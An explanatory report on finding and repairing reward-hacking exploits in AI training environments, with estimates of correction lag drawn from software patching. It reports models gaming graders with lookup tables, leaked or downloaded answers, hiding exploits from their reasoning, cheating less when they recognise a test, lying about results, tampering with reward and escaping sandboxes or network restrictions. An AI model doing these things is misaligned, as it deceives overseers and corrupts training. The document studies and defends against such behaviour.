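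Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe this work in unusual detail in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model to work in groups of up to nine agents, using 147 environments that ranged from software projects to trading simulations. The team checked the environments beforehand but discovered many kinds of flaw only when the model began to use them. During the run, the team merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Some dealt with crashes and broken tasks, but many closed exploits.

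### Sampling and flagging attempts

Zarov and colleagues audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. If those sessions were spread evenly over the 147 environments, each audit would cover about 70 to 700 sessions per environment. The smallest audits would then have a 95% chance of including an exploit that appears in about 4% of an environment's sessions, and the largest would have the same chance of including one that appears in about 0.4%. Late in the run, each training step contained about 14,400 attempts. If each attempt counts as one session, even the largest audit covered only about seven steps' worth of sessions.

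Including an exploit in the sample is not enough, because somebody or something has to recognize it. Nobody can read 100,000 sessions, so the team used four kinds of automatic check:

- Rules that every session should obey. For example, no session should have two final results.
- The share of sessions lost to crashes and other technical failures.
- Known warning signs in the model's commands and their output, such as an attempt to read the grader's files.
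- Unusual scores. The team looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had submitted.

The score checks can reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with the same score, which the model could get by reporting an error for every input. That score was 75% of what the best honest solution earned. An exploit that raises scores only slightly, and by varying amounts, could still pass all four checks.

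The most common flaw was much simpler and appeared in sixty environments, which revealed part of the reference answer to the model, usually through feedback, error messages or data attached to a result.

Teams can also search for flaws by asking a model to attack the grader, but how many they find depends on the model. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tried this on 49 programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong solutions that passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%.

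### Confirming that an alarm is real

Zarov and colleagues confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. In Rajan's experiments, when the attacking model could not see the reference solution, 28 of the 91 "exploits" that passed the tests were the correct fix, so a team that trusted the attacker would have tried to block correct answers.

Rajan caught the mistake by comparing each suspicious solution with the reference, first as text and then by running both on the same inputs. A solution can behave differently from the reference without being wrong. Among 873 solutions from a public training set, 169 gave a different result from the reference on a case the task described. A reviewing model judged 60 of these wrong and 91 harmless, for example because they returned the same items in another order, and could not decide about the other 18. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60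 but marked 32 more as wrong, so the true number of wrong solutions is uncertain.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. A team could measure this problem by having a second reviewer check a random sample of dismissed warnings. If five out of 100 turn out to be correct, the team can estimate that about 5% of all dismissed warnings were correct.

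### Fixing the flaw behind the exploit

After a narrow fix, a model often switches to another exploit. In some of the Avalon-M1 tasks, the model could find the fix for a bug by looking in the software project's later history. The team removed that history from one set of tasks. A later audit found that the model had instead downloaded the answer from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others, so the reward strongly favored the new exploit.

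Many tasks needed the internet to install software, so the team wrote rules about what each task could download instead of cutting off access. The team enforced these rules outside the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the model works, because the model could change almost anything inside it.

In another environment, the model had to write a compiler. One agent built a table of the correct outputs for the public test programs. The grader already made superficial changes to the programs to defeat such tables, but the agent's table ignored those changes and matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest solution scored 289. When the team changed the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6% of them. Zarov and colleagues regard new test programs for every grading as the complete fix, since a table cannot contain answers to programs that did not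 exist when the agent made it.

They conclude that a repair should enforce the property that makes a solution legitimate, which for the compiler is handling unfamiliar programs. If a repair only blocks one method of cheating, the model can still find another.

Instructions can also shift models from one exploit to another. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Strict instructions against cheating reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more. Counting only web searches would have overstated how well the instructions worked. After any repair, a team should therefore count exploits of every kind in that environment.

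When agents share their work, the team also has to clean up the shared records. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed agents a record of their teammates' submissions. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat in the record, 34% of agents cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. These results cover only what agents do after seeing an example, so they do not show how quickly training would make the habit of cheating permanent.

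### Verifying the repair

A good repair must stop the exploit from earning a reward and still reward correct solutions. Rajan used a language model to write extra tests for eight exploitable tasks, and a language model judge to assess whether those tests blocked the exploits. The judge classified seven tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran the tests on the exploits and the reference solutions, and found that only one task had been repaired.

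In a second run, 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference solution. Training on such a test would penalize the model for a correct answer. Rajan added a filter that discarded these tests, but the judge still made mistakes. Execution could check 42 of its verdicts that a filtered test blocked an exploit, and 16 of those were wrong.

Some errors came from Rajan's own scripts. One used the wrong versions of the exploits, and another skipped the parts of a solution it could not install and ran the tests anyway. Neither script reported an error. A verification script should stop when a step fails, or the team may believe it has tested a repair when it has tested something else.

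Automatic repair worked much better when Rajan required each test to reject the wrong solution and accept the reference. The system produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in a public training set. The other 34 need a different repair, or the team has to remove their tasks from training.

A verified repair covers only the exploits that somebody has found. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for evaluating models, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version, once without access to the tests and once with access, and still found exploits in 23 of them.

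Stricter graders can also block honest work. Zarov and colleagues made fixes in 23 environments where graders did this or where other problems hid results from the model. They warn that a mistaken zero reward is worse than a lost session, because the model learns from it as though it had failed. Such zeros often affect some kinds of behaviour more than others, so they bias learning as well as adding noise. A new check can first record what it would have blocked, so the team can look for mistakes before the check affects rewards.

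Repairs are hardest to verify when they change how the model describes its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of exploits that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

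Suppose the model used 100 exploits at the start and mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning, then used 126 at the end and mentioned 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would report that exploits had fallen by about 10%, when they had risen by 26%.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But teams can easily break this rule by accident. Anthropic also discovered that some of its runs had trained on the model's reasoning, and traced the problem to several configuration errors. Teams should verify a repair by examining what the model submitted, and use the reasoning only as additional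 evidence.

### Deciding whether to roll back

Repairing an environment does not immediately remove the habit the model learned there. The team can continue training and let the corrected reward discourage the exploit, or it can roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint.

In the earlier example, an exploit rises from 0.1% to 50% of attempts in 69 steps. If the corrected reward opposes the exploit as strongly as the flawed reward favored it, the exploit takes roughly another 69 steps to fall back to 0.1%. A rollback would discard at least the first 69 steps, including anything useful the model learned in them. If the exploit occurs only in the repaired environment, continuing training may be just as quick as rolling back.

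A rollback makes more sense when the habit has spread to tasks where nothing discourages it. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its model Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote the notes on tasks that did not. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned these habits.

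An experiment by Anthropic shows how far such habits can spread. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own environments that it knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Repairing the 80 environments afterwards would not by itself have undone this behavior.

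To choose a checkpoint, the team can test earlier and earlier ones until the exploit is no more common than before the run. Each test needs enough attempts to detect a rare exploit, since finding none in 300 attempts is still consistent with a share of up to about 1%. If the environment has not been repaired, an exploit that grows at 0.1 per step can go from 1% to 50% in 46 steps.

### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

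By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them. The company had built an automatic review of every environment, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. New flaws began to appear faster than people could remove them.

The correction lag grows when a team finds flaws faster than it can repair them. Suppose a team finds 50 flaws a week and can repair 40. The backlog grows by ten a week, so after 20 weeks 200 flaws are waiting. At 40 repairs a week, a flaw found then waits five weeks, and each further week adds almost two days to the wait.

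The team's own records will understate the lag. A flaw that the team repairs in week 20 was discovered in week 16, so it waited only four weeks, not counting the detection delay.

If the team can keep up, the lag is easy to estimate with Little's law, a basic result about queues:

N = λ · W.

Here N is the average number of open flaws, λ is the number that arrive each week, and W is the average number of weeks that each stays open. Over 100 weeks, 100λ flaws arrive and each stays open for W weeks on average, which makes 100λW "flaw-weeks". Adding up the number of open flaws each week gives 100N. Both totals count the same flaw-weeks, so N = λW. For example, a team that receives 30 flaws a week and averages 60 open flaws takes two weeks on average to repair each one. The law holds whatever order the team works in, as long as the backlog isn't growing or shrinking in the long run.

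A team also needs spare capacity because flaws arrive unevenly. The table is for a team that repairs one flaw at a time and can repair 40 a week on average, with random arrivals and repair times.

| New flaws per week | Average number open | Average time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 17 hours |
| 36 | 9 | 1.75 days |
| 39 | 39 | 1 week |
| 50 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 30 flaws a week to 39 adds less than a third to the work but makes the lag ten times as long.

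Wrongly dismissed alarms can hide a backlog of unrepaired flaws. Suppose reviewers receive reports of 50 real flaws a week and dismiss ten of them. The engineers can now handle the other 40, so the queue stops growing and the repair times look good. After 20 weeks, however, the 200 dismissed flaws are still affecting training, and nobody is working on them.

A modest increase in repair capacity clears an existing backlog slowly. If the team goes from 40 to 60 repairs a week while 50 new flaws keep arriving each week, it needs 20 weeks to clear a backlog of 200. If it stops new flaws from arriving instead, its current staff can clear the backlog in five weeks at 40 repairs a week.

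In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying software while the environments' owners tested and repaired their work. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

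A freeze on new environments does not prevent every new exploit, because a more capable model can find exploits in old environments. Anthropic says that some flawed environments still get past its checks. After its models broke into real computer systems during tests, the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, and it kept some paused until people could review each one. The lasting remedy for a backlog is to add environments more slowly than the team can check and repair them.

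### Are newer models cheating less?

The best evidence for optimism is that some recent models cheat very little. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, and the company repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

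A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives some of the other results in the table.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
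| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Both Gemini 4 models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although they may not be direct successors to it. The differences between developers also suggest that making models more capable does not inevitably lead to high cheating rates. Anthropic believes its work on training environments in the spring is a major reason its released models are unlikely to show more dangerous kinds of reward-seeking. The experiment with 80 flawed environments supports this, but the companies changed many other things between models, so the falling rates do not show how much the audits contributed.

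*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. How much cheating auditors find also depends on how closely they look. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks. When Kouremetis had 1,518 attempts audited individually, 37.1% of the successful ones under ordinary instructions involved cheating.

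A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) compared two versions of Claude Fable in an environment built to tempt them to cheat. The older version, 5.1, cheated in 57% of attempts and the newer one in 34%. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the older version still cheated in 53% of attempts, but the newer one cheated in only 7%. The newer version thus cheated about 40% less often than the older one without the line and 87% less often with it. These were quick, tentative experiments, and the second comparison used a single environment, but they suggest that a low cheating rate on an obvious test may overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. Audits of ordinary training attempts can help because they do not need a special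 test that the model could recognize.

Lower cheating rates also make real alarms easier to dismiss, because a larger share of alarms are false. Peralice nearly dismissed real alarms about Fable 5.2. The model seemed so honest that the few attempts marked as cheating looked like grader errors, until a closer reading showed that it had lied about the numbers in its own code.

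## Software patching as a source of expected lags

AI developers have published dates for very few of their corrections, so a team has few past cases for estimating how long its next one will take. Software security has much better records. Companies have been fixing flaws in their programs for decades, and several firms measure how quickly attackers exploit those flaws and how quickly defenders patch them. A team can use these records as a reference class, a set of similar past cases from which to estimate a new one.

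A flaw in a program corresponds to a flaw in a proxy, an attack to an exploit, and a patch to a repair. Attackers look for flaws they can profit from, much as an optimizer looks for high scores. The analogy is inexact in places, and some figures from software patching apply to proxies much better than others.

### Three clocks with different starts

| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Closest part of the correction lag |
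|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-exploit | The developer releases a fix, or someone publishes the flaw | Attackers first use the flaw | None: it locates the start of the lag |
| Time-to-patch | The developer learns of the flaw | The developer releases a fix | Diagnosis and repair |
| Time-to-remediate | The developer releases a fix, or someone publishes the flaw | The user installs the fix | Rollout |

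People measure patching lags from events they can see. A developer knows when a report arrived, but outsiders often don't, because researchers usually report flaws privately. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company gives developers time to issue a fix before it makes the details public. Outsiders can date the fix and the announcement, so they measure from those. The names of these measures can also be imprecise, as when the credit-rating company Moody's reports a "time to patch" that measures installation.

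Suppose a researcher privately reports a flaw on 1 March and attackers begin to use it on 24 March. The developer announces the flaw and releases a fix on 31 March, and a hospital installs the fix on 26 June. The time-to-patch is 30 days and the time-to-remediate is 87 days. The time-to-exploit is −7 days, because the attacks began a week before the fix came out.

For this hospital, the correction lag is 94 days, counted from the first attack. If both clocks start at the release of the fix, then

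correction lag = time-to-remediate − time-to-exploit.

If the attackers had waited until 30 April, the time-to-exploit would have been 30 days and the lag only 57.

Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers use it before a patch exists, and an n-day if they first use it afterwards. A zero-day therefore has a negative time-to-exploit when that time is measured from the date of the patch.

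Estimates of time-to-exploit can vary widely depending on the starting point. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that measures from disclosure, put the average for 2025 at one week. Google's security firm Mandiant, which measures from the patch, estimated minus one week for the same year, meaning that exploitation came before the patch. Estimates also depend on whose detections are counted. The first reports of attacks on a flaw called PHP2Shell came 19 minutes after its disclosure in October 2026, but Amazon had detected an attempt four days before the disclosure.

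### How the attackers sped up

Mandiant has the longest series. Help Net Security reports the figures for 2021 to 2023 in *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and the others in *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Year | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

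In 2018, a defender who installed every fix within a month of its release would have been ahead of the average attack. By 2025, the average attack came a week before the fix, so even installing it on the day of release would have been too late. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, Kutscher describes attacks before a patch is released as routine.

The average time between a flaw's patch and its exploitation can mislead because it combines flaws exploited before a patch (zero-days) with flaws exploited after one (n-days). If attackers use three flaws 10, 20 and 30 days after their patches and a fourth 90 days before its patch, the average is −7.5 days, although defenders had time to act on three of the four. Of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 analysis, 97 were zero-days and 41 were n-days. Attackers used 12% of the n-days within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within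 a month, according to CPO Magazine.

Attacks after the first one also matter. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the company patched it in July 2025, and three more used it afterwards. The average counts that flaw as a zero-day, but installing the patch quickly would still have kept out the three later groups.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides the company's newest counts of exploited vulnerabilities. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the totals, from which the monthly rates can be calculated.

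| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that attackers used | 127 (10.6 a month) | 141 (17.6 a month) |
| Zero-days among them | 8 a month | 11 a month |
| Flaws that Google rates high-risk | 28 (2.3 a month) | 75 (9.4 a month) |

Subtracting the zero-days leaves roughly 2.6 n-days, or flaws that already had a patch, a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. Attacks on n-days therefore grew faster than attacks on unpatched flaws. Google's researchers think attackers might be using AI to work out flaws from patches and announcements. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven.

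All these times measure how soon an attack comes if it comes at all. They include only flaws that attackers used, and attackers never use most flaws.

### How slowly the fixes arrive

Moody's published a comparable figure for defenders in October 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that flaws attackers are known to have used took a median of 87 days to patch after disclosure. For flaws with no known attacks, the median was 107 days.

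Moody's used data that the cybersecurity ratings company Bitsight compiled in February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years. The median therefore largely predates the surge in discoveries later in 2026, and Moody's warns that both attack and repair times may have changed since.

The median delay is only 19% shorter for flaws that attackers are known to be using. This difference is surprisingly small, since evidence of attacks is about the best reason to fix a flaw quickly. Some of the attacked flaws may be in systems that are unusually hard to update, which would hide part of the effect of urgency.

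If organizations installed fixes at a constant rate with a median of 87 days, 97% of systems would still be unpatched after four days, when the attacks on BeyondTrust's software began, and 79% after a month. Real organizations probably move faster in an emergency, but they would have to be many times faster to patch most systems within four days. Combining Mandiant's −7 days with Moody's 87 gives a typical lag of about three months. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since one figure is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different flaws.

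The timeline was shorter in a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents worked on their own once inside. According to an analysis by the security company Symantec, quoted by Coker, it took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin a response and another nine hours to contain the damage. Detection took about 1% of those 28 hours, so faster alarms would have made almost no difference, but someone on call overnight might have cut the lag by more than half.

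### What AI changed on both sides

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Monthly disclosures in the public CVE catalogue rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The year's total had reached 93,450 by 9 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks flaws and attacks on them.

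Google knew of attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The true share may be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed. Even if the share stays this low, attackers will be using twice as many flaws if the total number of flaws doubles.

Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. The best public record is that of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source developers search important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

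| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| The model suggested a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Someone reported it to the project's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The stages are not strictly nested. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly from Anthropic to maintainers and may include false alarms.

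VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the ledger contains 5,276 flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks them down into 217 marked fixed, 4,866 others reported to maintainers, and 193 not yet reported. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes.

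The German writer Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with the dashboard and found the individual numbers correct but VulnCheck's interpretation too harsh. The figure of 629 fixes includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, while the figure of 217 counts only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better guide to time-to-patch, because a patch protects users even if nobody updates its status. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed quietly. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

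Even the more favorable figures imply a long time-to-patch. A message on Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, quotes the dashboard as of 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, maintainers received about 21 more reports a day and released about three fixes a day. At those rates a backlog grows without limit, as it did for Anthropic's training environments. Even if all 629 patches known by November had fixed flaws from the first 1,596, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open. The share of real flaws left open is probably smaller, since some reports were wrong or duplicates.

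The main obstacle is checking the findings. In October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, and it described its human reviewers as the bottleneck. Nearly 5,000 unchecked reports went to maintainers who had asked for everything, which left the checking to them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published so far, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were awaiting assessment. Severity ratings don't help much with sorting the reports. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

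Cornelißen's project found 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects and checked each one before reporting it, and 80% have been fixed. The project is small and this favorable account comes from its founder, but the result fits the explanation. AI has shortened the detection delay in software, and diagnosis is now the slowest part. Automated patching may also shorten the later parts.

Attackers have become faster too. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* (2026) describes a campaign on 31 August 2026 against servers running PaperCut, a print management program. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks through its own network of sensors, attributes the campaign to a probably Russian-speaking attacker who used AI to develop and test the attack in a private laboratory while other AI processes compiled lists of targets. Once the attack worked, the attacker used it on real servers and breached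 eleven organizations within 26 seconds. The campaign reached 440 servers in 48 countries. These servers belonged to 395 organizations, according to Markovic's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026).

Like an exploit in training, the campaign had two phases, a slow search followed by rapid spread. If defenders had known about it, they might have interrupted it while the attacker was still preparing. After that, no process that involved a person reading an alert could have saved the first eleven.

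### Reasons for optimism and pessimism

By Google's count, over 99% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 have no known attacks. Even among the 2023 flaws that received media coverage, Mandiant knew of no attacks on 58%. For 2023 flaws with a published working demonstration, the figure was 72%. Attackers have limited time and prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and give access to something valuable. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and governments keep operating with software that takes months to fix.

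They can do so partly because exploiting a flaw is rarely enough to cause serious harm. Organizations have other defences and can often restore what they lose. Kutscher also notes that most successful break-ins in 2025 still resulted from human and organizational failures, so faster patching alone would not have stopped them.

But the average flaw is a poor guide to the danger, because attackers choose which flaws to use. Google rates only about 3% of flaws as worse than medium-risk, whether AI or people found them. Yet high-risk flaws made up 22% of the flaws attackers used in 2025 and 53% in the first eight months of 2026. A company could therefore fix 97% of its flaws promptly and still leave open most of the ones attackers want.

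Fixing a flaw can also point attackers to it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch came out, working from only a rough idea of what it was about. Developers have long relied on keeping a flaw secret while they prepare the fix. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, attackers may be able to start looking for it as soon as the developers begin to discuss it.

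On balance, the record supports limited optimism. Long lags have been survivable while attacks took skilled labour and hit a small share of targets. Moody's expects the high computing costs and restricted access that now limit fully autonomous attacks to be temporary, so slow repairs may be riskier in future than the record suggests.

### What carries over to proxies

AI developers have the clearest advantage in rollout, because a company that hosts its own model can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI's rollback of its flattering version of GPT-4o took about a day, compared with Moody's median of 87 days for installing a software fix. That median is far too pessimistic for the rollout of a hosted model. Cloud software has the same advantage, but Google notes that cloud providers often repair flaws in running services without giving them a CVE number, so the public records lean towards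 software that customers have to update themselves.

Software patching gives too optimistic an estimate of the lag for a model whose weights people can download. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the old copies. Most users of a printing program want the patch once they hear of it, but some people may keep an old model because the exploit is useful to them, in which case the rollout delay for those copies never ends.

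The low share of software flaws that are attacked should not be applied to training. Human attackers ignore most flaws because each one takes effort to investigate, but a training algorithm reinforces any exploit that appears in its samples and that the grader rewards. Suppose a run makes 10,000 attempts per step, each step takes four minutes, and one attempt in 100,000 contains a certain exploit. The first example appears after about 40 minutes on average. At a growth rate of 0.1 per step, the exploit then needs about 115 steps, or less than eight hours, to reach half of attempts. Li and colleagues showed that a mistake that earns reward on only one task may still fade, so the concern is flaws that many tasks share.

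Almost every exploit that a model discovers in training is also a zero-day, since people usually learn of it because the model has used it. Training has no counterpart to the n-day figures, or to the danger that a fix reveals the flaw, because the training algorithm does not use published announcements. That danger does apply to deployed agents with internet access and to users who share tricks. A company that publishes a corrected grader while other developers still train on the old one is in much the same position as a software maker whose customers have not updated.

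Of the lags in software patching, the delay in detection is probably the most applicable to proxies. Mandiant measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a system before anyone notices, and the median in 2025 was 14 days. It was about nine days when the organization noticed the intruder itself and 25 when an outsider told it. For espionage and for North Korean workers with false identities, both of which depend on looking normal, it was 122 days. An exploit that produces ordinary-looking answers with good scores is hard to notice for the same reason.

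### A worked estimate for a proxy

Suppose a company retrains its coding assistant every week, using the share of answers that users accept as the proxy. It fears that the assistant will learn to hide error messages so that users accept code that doesn't work. The company has never dealt with such an exploit and wants to know how long a correction would take. It also sells a downloadable version of the assistant.

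| Part of the lag | Basis for the estimate | Hosted version | Downloadable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mandiant's dwell times, with the company noticing or an outsider reporting | 9 days | 25 days |
| Diagnosis and repair | The company's own records of ordinary bugs | 7 days | 7 days |
| Rollout | OpenAI's rollback, or Moody's median | 1 day | 87 days |
| Total | | 17 days | 119 days |

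The middle row uses the company's own records rather than Glasswing's, which would be misleading because volunteers facing thousands of outside reports are much slower than engineers repairing a product they control. For the downloadable version, about half of the copies would be running the repair after 119 days, and some would never get it.

Next the company needs a growth rate. Suppose hidden errors start in 0.1% of answers, that share doubles every week, and the hosted assistant handles 100,000 tasks a day. After 17 days, the errors would be in about 0.5% of answers and would have affected about 4,400 tasks. If the company had to wait for an outside report, the lag would be 33 days, the share 2.6% and the number of affected tasks about 25,000. Noticing 16 days earlier would prevent the errors in more than four fifths of those tasks.

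Gradual adjustments can control an error that doubles weekly only if the lag is under about ten days. With a lag of 17 days, the company would have to close the exploit outright, for example by running the code before counting an answer as accepted, or stop the weekly retraining until it had a repair.

It should also prepare for a longer delay than the sum of typical delays. Hidden errors are hard to see, so Mandiant's 122 days may be a better estimate than nine, and the total would then be 130 days. If the exploit doubled weekly, nearly every answer would contain it by then. Someone would probably notice sooner, but a slower-growing exploit could go unnoticed for all 130 days. The easiest protection is to have an engineer run a random sample of accepted answers every week. With a sample of 600, the engineer should catch the exploit when it appears in 0.5% of answers, which happens after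 about 16 days.

Borrowed figures are only a starting point. If the company's first three corrections take 30, 45 and 60 days, it should plan the fourth around those times and look at which part of the lag made them so much longer than 17 days.

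## Shortening the lag or slowing the optimizer

A long lag looks less worrying if the AI that speeds up exploits also speeds up repairs. Anthropic gives this as a reason to automate alignment research, so that safety work can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expects automated researchers to do a huge amount of work testing and improving the ways people check AI systems. AI will probably shorten the lag, but whether that helps depends on how much faster exploits grow in the meantime.

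### When both sides speed up

If an error grows by itself, proportional corrections can control it only when its growth rate a times the lag τ is below 1. Suppose AI makes exploits grow c times as fast and also divides the lag by c. The product is then ca · τ/c, which is still aτ. If the team also reacts c times as strongly per day, the error follows the same course c times as fast, so a loop that was failing still fails, but sooner.

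Even the assumption that correction speeds up as much as the optimizer is generous, because people do not speed up with the computers. Suppose a correction takes ten days. People need two of them to judge whether an alarm is real and whether the repair is acceptable. Sampling, retraining and testing take the other eight, and AI can make that work ten times as fast. The lag falls to 2.8 days. If the optimizer also becomes ten times as fast, going from a to 10a, the product of its speed and the lag rises from 10a to 28a. By this measure the team is worse off by a factor of 2.8, although its lag is 72% shorter.

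The table assumes that the exploit originally grows at 0.05 per day, which means it doubles every two weeks.

| Speed-up of the optimizer and the automated work | Lag | Growth rate × lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 6 days | 0.6 |
| 5 times | 3.6 days | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 2.8 days | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 2.1 days | 10.4 |

The loop becomes uncontrollable at a sixfold speed-up. In general, if people account for a share h of the original lag, a c-fold speed-up multiplies the product by ch + (1 − h). Amdahl's law describes the same pattern in computing, where the part of a program that cannot be accelerated limits how much faster the whole program can run. To return the product to 0.5 after a tenfold speed-up, the people in this example would have to do their two days of judging in about five hours.

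The human part of the lag can be large, as it was in one incident at OpenAI in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes of an agent getting around its network restrictions during training. Reviewers stepped in three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours, so nearly nine tenths of the time passed after people had taken over.

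### Finding exploits before the run

The lag matters less if a team closes an exploit before the model can use it in training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a systematic attempt to do this for two large models. The company first removed files that could reveal solutions, such as build logs and later versions of the code, and restricted network access. It then had a "hack agent" attack the training environments, giving it cheats from early experiments as hints. The agent found many exploits that the company had never seen in training. Engineers closed them and reran the agent, which repeatedly exposed more, until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

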